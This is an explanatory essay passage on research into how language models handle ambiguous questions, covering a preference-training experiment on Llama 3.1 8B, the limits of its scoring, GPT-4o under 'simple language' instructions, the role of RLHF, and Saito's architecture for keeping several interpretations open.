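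In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 1,388 pairs of replies, each containing a good reply and one of the model's own mistakes. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one without a separate reward model. The ambiguous training conversations were all about flying. On new conversations about other properties, such as swimming or sweetness, the share of acceptable replies rose from 13% to 96%.

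The score overstates this improvement, because every clarifying question counted as acceptable. A model that replied "What do you mean?" to everything would have scored 100%. After training, 60% of replies were clarifying questions, 36% were hedged, and 4% answered outright. Ellinger and Groh also report a stricter measure, which requires a reply to mention both sensible readings and nothing else. By that measure, the share of good replies rose from about 4% to about 41%. This gain is smaller but more meaningful, because a model can't achieve it just by asking about everything.

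Training made the model ask needless questions. Ellinger and Groh also tested conversations with only one sensible reading, such as one about a helicopter and a drum. The original model usually answered these directly, but the trained one asked and hedged much more often. Only nine of the 1,388 training pairs came from conversations of this kind, so the training data had many examples of when to ask and very few of when not to. Ellinger and Groh recommend adding more conversations like these but did not test whether that helps.

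The new behaviour also appeared with a different kind of ambiguity. When users asked in Russian for the definition of a word with several meanings, the original Llama mentioned or acknowledged more than one meaning in 7% of replies, while the trained model did so in almost all of its replies. It did so much less often when users asked for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old. In English, the trained model acknowledged several meanings in 13% of such replies, compared with 98% when users asked for an ordinary definition.

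Requests for simple language had a similar effect on models without this training. GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of the English conversations with two readings, but to only 18% when the user added "Respond in simple language". A child could understand "Do you mean the owl or the helicopter?", so using simple language doesn't require choosing one reading. The instruction may instead lead the model to imitate short, definite explanations from its training data.

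Ellinger and Groh suspect that RLHF discourages clarification, because raters usually judge a single reply and never see how much a clarifying question would have helped later. They also cite work suggesting that raters like long replies covering every possibility. If so, human preferences might produce lists on some questions and single answers on others. Their experiment can't show where the original habit came from, since a later round of training can remove a habit whether or not an earlier round created it. Testing the same model before and after RLHF, as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement, would help find the source.

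### Whether the architecture forces a choice

Language models may also settle questions early because of how they represent meaning. Saito (2025), in *NRR-Core*, proposes an architecture that stores several interpretations side by side and keeps them after the system answers. In a July 2026 revision, he suggests that some failures with ambiguity may stem partly from assumptions built into existing architectures. He does not claim to have found a universal cause, and he notes that a system can give one answer without erasing the alternatives.

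His experiment used small classifiers to label "bank" as either a financial institution or the side of a river. They received a sentence such as "The bank is solid", then a cue such as "investor" or "ducks". One classifier stored a single list of numbers for "bank", while the other stored two and had a gate that chose between them based on the cue.

Before the cue arrived, the entropy of the ordinary classifier's output averaged 0.15 bits, about the same as a 98–2 split between the meanings. The two-list classifier averaged 0.91 bits, roughly a 67–33 split. Both were always right once they had the cue. Saito's design can therefore remain uncertain until the cue arrives and then settle on the right meaning.

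The difference need not come from the architecture alone. The gate stays balanced when there is no cue, which builds some of the uncertainty into the design. But standard training would also push an ordinary classifier toward 50–50 on "The bank is solid" if its training data included that sentence without a cue, labelled as each meaning half the time. Saito acknowledges that the experiment doesn't establish a universal cause or show that his design beats an ordinary one of the same size. The experiment also didn't involve modern language models, which adjust their representation of each word to its context.

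Ellinger and Groh changed how Llama responded to ambiguity without changing its architecture, which counts against a strong version of the architectural hypothesis, in which existing models cannot leave a question open. Producing one word at a time doesn't force a model to choose a reading, because it can use the next words to ask a clarifying question. When Tsvilodub and colleagues' reasoning models identified missing information and then answered anyway, the problem was still in the text they were working with.

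An architecture might still make early commitment easier to learn or harder to recover from, even if training can overcome it. A separate record of unused readings might help in long conversations, where a model's earlier answer affects its later ones. But it would not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading doesn't depend on how a model works inside, so it applies to Saito's design too. A system that stored all three actresses' names would still learn to give only one if asking a clarifying question scored zero.
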